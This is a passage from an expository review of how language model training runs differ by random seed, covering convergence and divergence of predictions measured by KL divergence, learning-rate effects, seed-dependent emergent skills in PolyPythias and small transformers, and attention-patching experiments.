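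A model may also pass a test without learning the grammatical rule the test was designed to measure. Of the three skills compared with children's, the hardest was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. The models did no better than chance when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, so they had probably learned to match the verb to the nearest noun. The shared order of the three skills is therefore a finding about test scores, and may not be the order in which the models learn the grammatical rules.

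Choshen and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on 67 grammatical tests at every checkpoint and correlated the scores between models, a method that doesn't depend on when a model crosses a threshold. The scores of four small GPT-2 models with different initializations were highly correlated from step 10,000 onwards. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the initialization, though the effect of the text shrank as training went on.

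Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so the team compared them when they were equally good at predicting text rather than at the same training step. The correlation between a small and a larger GPT-2 then stayed above 0.9 throughout training. The two were most similar when their average accuracy was about equal, so a model's overall performance was a good guide to which grammatical patterns it had learned. 5-gram models had different strengths and weaknesses from the GPT-2 models even when their average accuracy was similar, so the shared order can't come simply from some tests being easier for any program that predicts text.

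### Does the training schedule set the dates?

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. In the Pythia recipe, it rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve. Every seed follows the same schedule, so if a change occurs at the same step in ten runs, the schedule might be causing it, rather than the model having learned enough for the change to happen.

The subspace angles give good reason to take this possibility seriously. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the angles roughly follow the learning rate. They peak at around step 2,000, when warm-up ends, and then decline. Larger updates should change the representations more, whatever the model is learning. It is also unsurprising that the models' answers settle late in training, since the updates are small by then.

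Checkpoint spacing may contribute to the same peak. If the team compared every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the gap between them first reached its full 1,000 steps at step 2,000. A model can change more over a wider gap, so the angle would tend to rise until step 2,000 even without a warm-up.

The learning-rate schedule alone can't explain all of the timing. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, although the opposite was true of the two GPT-2 sizes. Nishida and colleagues likewise found that several changes came later in smaller models. Developers often choose a different maximum learning rate for each size, which weakens these comparisons. Still, a warm-up that ends at the same step for every size can't by itself make one size change before another.

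The phases don't start after the same amount of text in every model either. The OpenWebText models that Michaelov and colleagues studied processed about a quarter as many tokens per step as the Pythia models, yet generally entered the phases in fewer steps.

Some changes also happen while the learning rate is changing smoothly. Nishida and colleagues measured how far the training texts moved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model towards its final weights. The effect was largest at around step 40,000, long after the learning rate had begun to fall. From about step 70,000, a growing share of texts pushed the weights away from their final values, although the learning rate was still declining smoothly. The setbacks on individual tokens are even harder to explain by the schedule alone, because the tokens' losses rise and fall at different times under the same learning rate.

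The learning-rate schedule is a more serious problem for claims about when events happen than for claims about their order, because a change in the learning rate could speed up or slow down the move from word frequencies to longer contexts without reversing it. None of these studies varied the schedule while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed, so they can't establish how far the timing would shift. A direct test would train several seeds with the usual warm-up and several with one twice as long. If the peak in the subspace angles moved from step 2,000 to step 4,000 while accuracy still began to rise near step 1,000, the warm-up would explain the timing of the peak but not the timing of the rise in accuracy.

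## When the predictions of different runs grow apart

Runs that pass through the same phases can still make different predictions. The high correlations that Michaelov and colleagues found between small models show that the models tend to find the same words likely or unlikely, but not that they give those words the same probabilities. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities themselves in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The runs' predictions became more alike early in training, then less alike even though all the runs were improving. How much they converged again after that depended on the size of the model.

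### Measuring the distance between two runs

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of next-token probabilities, Q, is from another, P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the tokens in a text follow P, KL(P ‖ Q) is the extra loss a model incurs by predicting Q instead of P. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

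Fehlauer and colleagues take the KL divergence between the predictions of two runs in the same context, average it over pairs of runs, and put a minus sign in front. They call the result convergence, and average it over many contexts to get one figure for each model size and training step. It can't exceed 0, and a rise means that the runs are becoming more alike. (This is a narrower use of the word than in "convergent outcome".)

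They prefer this measure because correlations can be misleading in both directions. Two untrained models each give almost the same probability to every token, with small random differences. Their predictions are nearly identical, but the correlation between them is close to 0 because these differences are unrelated.

Conversely, two runs can have perfectly correlated log probabilities and still make different predictions if they differ only in how confident they are. Suppose run A gives three tokens the probabilities 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21, and run B gives them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. From each token to the next, A's probability falls by a factor of four and B's by a factor of two, so the logarithms of the probabilities are perfectly correlated. But A gives the first token a probability of 76% and B gives it 57%, and the KL divergence from A to B is 0.09 nats.

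The study used PolyPythias seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at all five sizes, with checkpoints at step 0, every power of two up to step 512, and then steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. The contexts came from the Pile's validation set, which is kept out of training, and covered 4,662 tokens, little more than two of Pythia's training sequences. The study lists the small sample and the use of English text among its limitations.

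The choice of seeds also matters at 410M, where seed 3 is one of the two outlier runs with loss spikes. Four of the ten pairs formed by the five runs include seed 3, so the study may understate how similar normal 410M runs are late in training.

### Four phases

Until about step 16, the similarity between runs hardly changes. Their starting weights make all tokens about equally likely, and the learning rate is still very small. Fehlauer and colleagues call this period the uniform phase.

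Between steps 16 and 256, the sharp-convergence phase, the runs' predictions quickly become more alike. The models learn how common each token is and predict accordingly, whatever the context. All the runs train on the same corpus, so they learn the same frequencies.

Another experiment supports this timing for the end of the phase. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, generated nonsense text by drawing tokens at random according to their frequency in the Pile. A model does well on such text if it predicts from frequency alone. The Pythia models' loss on this text was lowest between steps 64 and 256 and then rose until about step 1,000. The curves were nearly the same for every seed, so different runs stop relying mainly on token frequency at about the same time.

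The runs' predictions then grow apart between steps 256 and 2,000, the sharp-divergence phase. The models are beginning to use context, and Fehlauer and colleagues infer that different runs at first use it in quite different ways. Before this phase, the runs' predictions were about equally similar in every context, as expected of models that ignore context. From this phase on, they agree closely in some contexts and much less in others. Agreement on benchmark answers, measured by kappa, peaked later, near step 1,000. This is possible because two models can choose the same answer while their probabilities move apart.

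After about step 2,000, the runs enter a slow-reconvergence phase, in which their predictions gradually become more alike again. Larger models reconverge faster. In the smallest models, the similarity mostly levels off and ends near its value before training, so almost all of their training has brought them no closer together. Their final predictions still aren't wildly different, because untrained models already make fairly similar predictions.

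### How runs can improve and still diverge

The loss of the Pythia models falls throughout training, even while the runs grow apart. Runs can all get closer to the same target while moving further from each other, as a small example shows.

Suppose that only three tokens exist, and that the text so far is "For breakfast she had". In the training data, the next token is "toast" half the time, "eggs" half the time, and never "of". Two runs begin with no preference and then learn as follows:

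| | toast | eggs | of |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both runs at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Run A later | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Run B later | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

At the start, the divergence of each run from the truth is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.333) for "toast" and the same again for "eggs", or 0.405 nats in total. "Of" adds nothing because its true probability is 0. Later, the divergence of run A from the truth is

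0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.178 nats.

Run B has the same figure because it makes the same error with the two foods swapped. Each run's average loss falls from 1.099 to 0.871.

The divergence between the runs was 0 at the start, when they were identical. Now it is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.25) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.7) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.05) = 0.463 nats.

Both runs have improved because they learned that "of" is a poor continuation. But A assigns too much probability to "toast" and B to "eggs", so their predictions now differ more from each other than from the true distribution.

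If both runs learned the true probabilities, their predictions would become identical again. Runs can therefore grow apart only while their predictions are imperfect, and runs of a model too small to learn the true probabilities may never fully agree again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that stable predictions may require a certain model size.

### Where the runs disagree most

Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped the contexts by the token that came next in the text. The KL calculation doesn't depend on which token came next, because it compares the probabilities the models give to all possible tokens. A finding about nouns therefore applies to places in the text where a noun came next.

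When the next token was common, the runs' predictions stopped growing apart relatively early and stayed fairly similar. When it was rare, they diverged much further, and by the end of training they were less alike than before it began. The paper's main text describes the token frequencies as counts over the Pile's validation set, but its appendix describes them as counts over the study's own sample. If the appendix is right, the rarest group could include many tokens that are reasonably common in English, because a sample of 4,662 tokens would contain them only once or twice.

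The runs also agreed more before function words, such as "the", "she" and "must", than before nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the 410M models, similarity between runs ended at or below its step 0 level for all three kinds of noun in the analysis. Agreement was generally higher for verbs, especially base forms, past tenses and forms like "runs", but lower for participles, such as "running" and "eaten", than for other verbs.

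The divergence between runs varied widely by token. It was 0.06 for "'t", the end of words like "don't", and 0.41 for "founded", which was near the middle of the ranking. For "LEY", a fragment of a word in capitals, it was 2.87. After "don", few continuations are plausible, whereas completing an unusual name requires specific knowledge.

Runs agreed strongly on tokens that were very easy for the fully trained model to predict. But agreement differed little between tokens with a final surprisal of 1 bit (a probability of one half) and those with 8 bits (a probability of 1 in 256).

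Function words are also common, so frequency could partly explain the difference between word classes. Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included word class, frequency, model size and the class of the preceding token, and report that it supports their main results. Frequency had almost no effect until about step 256, when it began to make the runs more alike.

Chang and colleagues reached a different result for word classes in their five GPT-2 runs. Frequency explained 19.5% of the variation in how much a token's learning curve differed between runs. After they accounted for frequency and several other properties, word class explained only another 2.6%. Nouns still varied more than verbs and adjectives, but function words were not consistently more stable and tended to vary a good deal. Their measure uses only the probability of the actual next token, so the two results don't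 directly contradict each other. Still, Chang and colleagues' findings make frequency a safer explanation than grammar for much of the stability before function words.

### Grammar tests, BERT models and a second scale

To see whether the phases also appear in a test of a particular skill, Fehlauer and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They divided each sentence's probability by the total for its pair, so that the two added up to 1, and used the results to calculate the KL divergence between runs. If one run gives the grammatical sentence 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, both are correct on that pair, but the divergence from the first to the second is 0.23 nats. The runs' similarity on BLiMP broadly followed the same four phases.

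The intermediate checkpoints of the MultiBERTs begin too late to show the uniform and sharp-convergence phases, so they cover only the second half of the pattern. Fehlauer and colleagues found a sharp divergence and then a slow reconvergence in these models too, which suggests that the later phases don't depend on predicting text from left to right. They could not measure the KL divergence between a MultiBERTs model and a Pythia model, because it requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

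Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, avoided this restriction by estimating KL divergence from the probabilities that models give to whole passages. They used 10,000 passages from the Pile and seven of the 410M PolyPythias runs, leaving out the two outliers. At the end of training, the average divergence between two runs was about 0.12 bits per byte. Divergence was greater between a 410M model and larger Pythia models, ranging from 0.28 for the 1B model to 1.7 for the 6.9B model.

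The distance between the seven runs also varied little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.007. This rules out a large split into two groups with clearly different predictions on ordinary text, because pairs within a group would then have been closer than pairs from different groups. The runs could still differ sharply on a particular skill that affects only a few tokens in each passage.

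### What changes around step 2,000

The runs begin to reconverge at about the time the models become better at using distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the use of distant context by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text from the preceding 400 tokens and from only the preceding 50. The advantage of the longer context started to grow near step 2,000, and they take this as a sign that induction heads were forming. They suggest that these heads may help stabilize training.

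The only evidence for this so far is that the two changes coincide, and the timing is known only roughly because the study's neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 4,000. The researchers did not remove or delay the induction heads to see whether the runs would still reconverge. If the smallest models also form induction heads but barely reconverge, induction heads alone can't be enough to cause reconvergence.

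In the runs Fehlauer and colleagues studied, the learning-rate warm-up ends at about the same time as the divergence, and they acknowledge that warm-up may affect the early phases. It can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest models share the same learning rates and still differ in how alike their runs become. The end of warm-up also doesn't seem to trigger the divergence, because Chang and colleagues' runs began to diverge after about step 1,000, while their warm-up lasted until step 10,000.

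Belrose and colleagues tested the effect of warm-up more directly by training 14M and 70M Pythia models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps. The longer warm-up did not consistently change the shape of the loss curves on randomly generated text, which makes it less likely that the word-frequency stage results from the usual schedule. But they did not measure the distance between runs trained this way, so the start of reconvergence could still depend on when warm-up ends.

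The later decline in the learning rate may also explain some of the reconvergence. Kishino and colleagues found that the predictions of a 410M model changed by 0.069 bits per byte between steps 10,000 and 11,000, but by only 0.023 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. If part of this change is random, it adds to the distance between runs at each checkpoint, and the runs would draw closer as the changes became smaller. This randomness can't explain much of the distance that remains at the end, because the typical change between neighbouring checkpoints over the last 50,000 steps was about 0.01 bits per byte, roughly a tenth of the distance between two finished runs.

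## Skills that some runs acquire and others never do

Two runs can make similar predictions on ordinary text and still differ completely on a skill that few tokens depend on. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, the runs formed two separate groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in the training data and one that could not. Larger models succeeded more often. Zhao and colleagues argue that when a skill seems to appear suddenly at a certain model size, the probability that a run acquires it may actually be rising gradually with size.

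### The dispute over sudden jumps

Most test scores improve smoothly as models grow, but a few stay near zero over a range of sizes and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. A common interpretation is that each emergent skill appears once a model reaches a certain size.

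Some runs never learn certain tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many jumps in ability are a "mirage". In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they blame "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics". Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model has a 0.5 probability of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 per digit the figure is 11%, at 0.9 it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

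Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump, though. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team found that 8% of the most sudden-looking tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, remained emergent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the squared error of its probabilities all improved sharply once the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain value.

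Studies of how scores change with model size usually train one model at each size, so researchers can't distinguish a skill that requires at least 1 billion parameters from one that 30% of smaller runs would also have acquired.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

If runs fall into a successful group and a failing group, the mean score across seeds is

mean score = p × (mean of successes) + (1 − p) × (mean of failures),

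where p is the probability that a run succeeds.

Suppose that successful runs score 0.9 on average, failing runs score 0, and the probability p that a run succeeds rises from 0.3 in a smaller model to 0.6 in a larger one. The mean score then rises from 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. But the most common result jumps from 0 to 0.9, because most runs of the smaller model fail and most runs of the larger one succeed. If p rose through 0.4 and 0.5 at sizes in between, the mean would pass through 0.36 and 0.45, but the most common result would still jump directly from 0 to 0.9.

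A researcher who trains one model of each size could see any of four outcomes:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | A sudden breakthrough |
| Fails | Fails | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | None |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | None |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | A collapse |

Using the same seed for both models doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights a seed produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

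Two measures from the BIG-Bench project describe how scores change with model size. Both divide the total change in score across model sizes by a typical change from one size to the next. "Linearity" uses the root mean square of those changes, which one big jump dominates, and "breakthroughness" uses the root median square, which the size of that jump doesn't affect. Five models with scores of 1%, 2%, 3%, 90% and 92% would have a breakthroughness of about 58 and a linearity of about 2. If the scores rose in equal steps, both values would be 4. Zhao and colleagues used these measures to search 250 seeds on a counting task. Seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although the models had the same training data and settings. Picking the extremes out of 250 seeds exaggerates the contrast, but the result shows that the same training setup can produce either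 a sudden jump or a steady rise.

### Adding numbers longer than any in training

In the main experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits. They wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, so they could work out the carries as they went. The problems also contained labels showing which digits belonged together.

Zhao and colleagues trained models from 200 random seeds at each size. In one series they fixed the depth at 6 layers and varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and in the other they fixed the width at 8 heads per layer and varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers. They counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit answers exactly right.

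None of the smallest models succeeded. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one, with more runs in the high cluster as model size increased. The most common score jumped at a particular size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, except between two and three layers. Some runs failed even in the largest models.

The successful group appeared abruptly, at 3 layers in one series and 2 heads in the other. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The fixed-size view is therefore partly right, because models below the minimum can't learn the skill with any seed. But the most common score jumped only at a larger size, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum. The exact minimum is uncertain, because an appendix lists two-layer models among those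 with the clearest split between success and failure.

In the lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all". This overstates their results. The probability of success grew gradually above the minimum, but crossing the minimum made a sudden difference, and individual runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed.

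Exact-match accuracy is an all-or-nothing metric of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues warn about, so the team also scored the models without it. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any answer token, then averaged these losses over all problems. Averaging over every token would hide the failures, because a model can get nearly all the digits right and still get the sum wrong. Small differences in the token losses can only produce small differences in this score, but the two clusters remained.

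#### When larger models fail more often

The counting task shows why it helps to keep the two parts of the mean separate. A model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from one to the other. Zhao and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on 60. One-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at length 30, but all failed at length 60, which is good evidence that generalizing to longer sequences requires a minimum depth.

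With four layers, widening the model at first lowered the mean score and then raised it. The mean among successful runs, which the team defined here as those scoring above 50%, rose throughout. The overall mean fell because fewer runs succeeded. For example, if the probability of success dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 while the mean among successful runs rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the overall mean would fall from 0.56 to 0.45, assuming that failures score 0. A researcher who saw only the overall means might conclude that wider models count less well, even though the wider models that learned to count did so more accurately.

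### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

To avoid training hundreds of language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and randomized the weights in the last attention layer and in the output head, which turns the model's final representation into a probability for each token. They then resumed training, updating all the weights, on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture.

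| Model | MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5B | 10% | Near 0% in one cluster, 25% or more in the other |
| 0.5B | Over 20% | Around or above 25% in every run |
| 1.5B | 10% | Around or above 25% in every run |

Random guessing would give 25%, so a model that scores near 0% is failing to answer in the multiple-choice format. The models in the successful cluster relearned the format, but only those clearly above 25% also recovered some of the knowledge that the exam tests. The split between the clusters therefore reflects whether a model can answer in the required format more than whether it knows the subjects.

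The 1.5B model also produced two clusters, but with a smaller share of MMLU questions in the mixture. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models acquire the skill more reliably from the same data. But they trained the 1.5B model for five passes through the data and the 0.5B model for only two, so some of the difference could come from the extra training. The number of 1.5B runs is unclear. The main text gives 80 per mixture for both models, whereas an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B mixtures because of limited computing resources.

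#### Are there really two clusters?

A histogram can show two peaks by chance, especially with few runs. Zhao and colleagues therefore used Hartigan's dip test, which starts from a curve showing the share of runs at or below each score. If half the runs score near 0% and half near 30%, this curve climbs to 0.5, stays flat, and then climbs to 1. If the scores have a single peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and shallower after it, so it can't have a flat stretch in the middle. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve for a single-peaked distribution. The test estimates how often a sample of the same size from a single-peaked distribution would have a dip at least that large.

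For the 0.5B model with 10% MMLU data, a distribution with a single peak would produce a dip this large in the loss less than once in a thousand times. The loss is a continuous measure, so a pass mark can't have created the clusters. In some cases the loss revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden, such as in the 5% runs, where most models scored near zero. The evidence for extra clusters in the 1.5B model is weaker if it comes from only 20 runs. The dip test also can't show what separates the clusters. Models that fail to give a valid option probably also assign a low probability to the right one, so the loss may reflect the same formatting failure as accuracy.

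The training losses of the same models were distributed around a single, nearly symmetrical peak, so the low cluster probably doesn't consist of runs that went wrong generally. Such runs do sometimes occur. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight language models trained from different seeds ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, while the other five ended between 19.0 and 19.7. Anyone monitoring the loss would notice those three, but not a Qwen run that failed to relearn the exam format.

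Runs with nearly the same loss on ordinary text can differ in their MMLU results, which is evidence against the idea that loss determines a model's skills. Loss could still be a good predictor of the average result across runs, or of how likely a run is to succeed.

#### What a new last layer can and can't show

Replacing part of a finished model is a poor substitute for training it again, because all 80 copies of a Qwen model inherit most of their weights from one original run, which had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment tests how reliably a model with part of it replaced relearns the format from a small amount of data. A model learning the format for the first time might behave differently.

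Short training on little data can by itself split runs into clusters. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a 1.5B model to imitate another model on about 700 examples, some runs collapsed and others didn't. Three to six seeds per condition are too few to establish how often this happens, but the result is a reason to suspect that the Qwen clusters reflect the retraining procedure as well as the model's capacity.

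Runs that share part of their training can also look more alike than independent runs would. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a 1.6B model to 90% of its planned length, then finished the run three times with different data. The three versions scored 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3% on MMLU. Before the split, the model had probably already acquired or missed any skills that depended on its seed.

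Zhao and colleagues' clearest cases come from models trained from scratch on artificial data, in experiments on addition, counting, and forming English questions. But a model that learns only addition doesn't have to divide its capacity among thousands of skills, as a language model does.

### Fresh runs on ordinary text

The PolyPythias runs are a more realistic test because each trained from new starting weights on ordinary text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether ten runs at each of the five sizes could complete a repeated string of numbers. A run passed if, at the end of training, its most probable next token was correct. All ten runs passed at 160M and at 410M, but some runs at the smaller sizes never learned the skill. The runs that passed learned it at different steps.

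This confirms that success can depend on the seed in ordinary language model training, and that it becomes more likely with model size. It doesn't confirm the two clusters, because ten pass-or-fail results can't show how the underlying scores are distributed. Baherwani and colleagues also tested each skill with a single prompt, and the choice of prompt matters. When they compared several examples of the copying task at 410M, they included only the runs that solved every example, and only seven of the ten appear. The other three presumably failed at least one example, although all ten had passed on the original prompt. One of the seven is seed 4, an outlier with poor benchmark scores, so a run can do badly in general and still learn to copy.

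There is little evidence above 410 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens, and that much of the variation remained when only the initialization changed. Eight runs are too few to tell whether the results form two clusters or just vary widely. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3B models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across a set of tests. Seeds evidently made little difference to overall performance, but an average over many tests could hide a failure on one of them. Three runs are also too few to rule out such failures, since a skill that one run in five fails to acquire would appear in all three about half the time.

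#### Why size might improve the odds

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head has a separate chance of learning a useful attention pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn it. If each head had a 1% chance, whatever the model's size, and one head were enough, a model with 48 heads would succeed 38% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁸). A model with 144 heads, like Pythia 160M, would succeed 76% of the time, and one with 384 heads, like Pythia 410M, 98% of the time.

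Their experiments on artificial tasks give this idea some support. Models with more heads learned better, even at the same total width, on a task whose main difficulty was finding which earlier tokens mattered. However, the calculation is too simple for the Pythia models. Baherwani and colleagues found that the skills there depended on several heads with complementary patterns, and heads in the same model don't learn independently.

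Larger models aren't always more likely to acquire a skill. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to sort lists of 16 numbers. Every model learned to do this, but only some could also sort much longer lists. The models that could sort longer lists used the attention in both layers. When the researchers disabled the second layer's attention, accuracy either stayed the same or fell to about zero in nearly every model.

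In one set of 100 seeds, 26% of the models learned the method that works on longer lists. In another experiment, the share fell from all models to none as the researchers increased the embedding size (how many numbers represent each token) from 32 to 80. Gatmiry and colleagues think the wider models could solve the training task with one attention layer and so needed the second less. A larger model may therefore be more likely to learn a method that works only on lists like those in its training data.

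The scale of the starting weights mattered just as much. Gatmiry and colleagues normally drew the weights in both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01. When they raised it to 0.013 in the second layer alone, all 100 models learned the method that works on longer lists. When they raised it to 0.012 in the first layer instead, none did.

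## When a skill appears in each run

The PolyPythias runs that learned to complete a repeated string of numbers did so at different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues measured when this skill and three others appeared in the runs at all five model sizes, and found that the timing depended heavily on the seed. This is surprising because the broad phases of training begin at similar steps in most runs. Part of the explanation is that the phases describe averages over many predictions, while the timing of each skill was measured from a single prediction.

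### Dating a skill with one prompt

Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt for each skill:

| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string of numbers, then the same string without its last number | The missing number |
| In-context repetition | A text that contains "atten" followed by "tion", and later "atten" again | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | The start of a numbered list | The next entry |
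| Indirect object identification | A sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away | "Mary" |

The point of emergence is the first step at which a run passes, meaning that the correct token is its most probable next token. If p_t(y | x) is the probability that the model at step t gives to token y after prompt x, and y* is the correct token, it is the smallest t for which

arg max_y p_t(y | x) = y*.

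A binary search estimates when a skill appears by testing about eight of the 154 checkpoints. The researchers first test the final checkpoint. If it fails, they count the skill as never acquired. If it passes, they test a checkpoint halfway back, and keep halving the interval until they find a failing checkpoint right before a passing one. If the model fails at step 41,000 and passes at step 42,000, the estimate is the midpoint, 41,500, which can be wrong by up to 500 steps.

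The search assumes that a model never loses a skill it has learned. If a run passed at step 20,000, failed at 30,000 and passed again at 50,000, the search might return the later date. A run that lost the skill before the end would count as never having learned it. Baherwani and colleagues report that they checked this assumption and it held. The check was necessary because predictions of individual tokens often get worse at points during training, and Pythia models go through a stage in which they favour "John" over "Mary".

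The strict pass mark should also make lucky early passes rare, because "Mary" has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. If a test offers only two names, an untrained model gets half the answers right by luck and can later get them wrong. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) instead guards against flukes by requiring accuracy of at least 0.5 at three or more checkpoints in a row.

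The skill's sudden appearance seems to be more than an effect of the pass mark, which can make gradual progress look sudden. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article that accompanies the study, reports that in one 410M run the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "short" here still means at least 1,000 steps.

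### How far apart the dates are

Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average, and in more of the runs. Zhao and colleagues had also found that success rates rose with model size on other tasks. In-context repetition appeared early even in small models, whereas many runs of models about the size of GPT-2 Small never passed the Mary-and-John test. A model can fail that test even if it prefers "Mary" to "John", because a word such as "the" may be more probable than either.

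Baherwani and colleagues plot when a skill appears in each run but don't quantify the spread. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports the spread for a different set of models, trained at six sizes with three seeds each. On the hard tasks, the timing typically differed between seeds by 300 to 3,600 steps. The models still learned easy tasks early and hard tasks late with every seed.

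Using a single prompt makes the reported spread harder to interpret, because some of it could come from the choice of prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model can pass different prompts for the same task at different times. Suppose one run passes a first copying prompt at step 40,000 and a second at step 60,000, while another run passes the second at step 40,000 and the first at step 60,000. Either prompt alone would put the runs 20,000 steps apart, although both average 50,000 steps. The researchers suspect that one part of the model does the copying while others determine when to copy, and that these parts may develop at different rates.

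In the main PolyPythias runs, the seed changes both the initialization and the data order. The differences in when a skill appears have been attributed to initialization, but these runs can't show which of the two is responsible.

### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

When the copying skill appeared, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. That could be a coincidence, or a side effect of some other change. To test whether the new patterns cause the skill, Baherwani and colleagues transferred them into the model as it was just before the jump.

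An attention head adds up information from earlier tokens in proportion to the weight it gives each one. If S is the table of weights and V is the information, the head's output is SV. The experiment replaces S and leaves V alone:

1. Run the first checkpoint that passes on the prompt, and record the weights S′ in every head.
2. Run the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, but make one head use S′ instead of its own S, so that its output becomes S′V.
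3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct token.
4. Repeat for every head, then patch the 16 most effective heads together.

Patching the 16 heads, about 4% of the 384 in a 410M model, recovered most of the jump in probability. For copying, patching two heads was enough. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model needed to copy. In the Mary-and-John task, one head attended to the wrong name, "John", before the skill appeared, and most of that attention then moved to "Mary".

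The earlier model evidently had most of what it needed to use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens. This is much better evidence of causation than two curves rising together. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result, which makes a large effect more likely. They also excluded heads whose attention to the first token had increased throughout the prompt, because many of the most effective heads at early checkpoints were turning into attention sinks. Other changes in the model may therefore have contributed.

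The test also can't show what produced the new patterns. A head computes its attention pattern from the output of earlier layers, so a change in one of those layers could alter the pattern even if the head's own parameters had barely changed. Patching would carry the effect of that change into the earlier model too.

To test whether different prompts rely on the same heads, the researchers compared the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts in seven of the 410M runs. On average, 23% of the heads in either set were in both, compared with about 5% for sets chosen at random. The overlap was 45% in the original Pythia run but only 7% in the run with seed 9, barely above chance. This is a small check, since the counts are exactly what comparing two prompts per run would give, but it suggests that most of the runs reuse some heads across prompts, even if they pass the prompts at different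 times.

### A task with a known attention pattern

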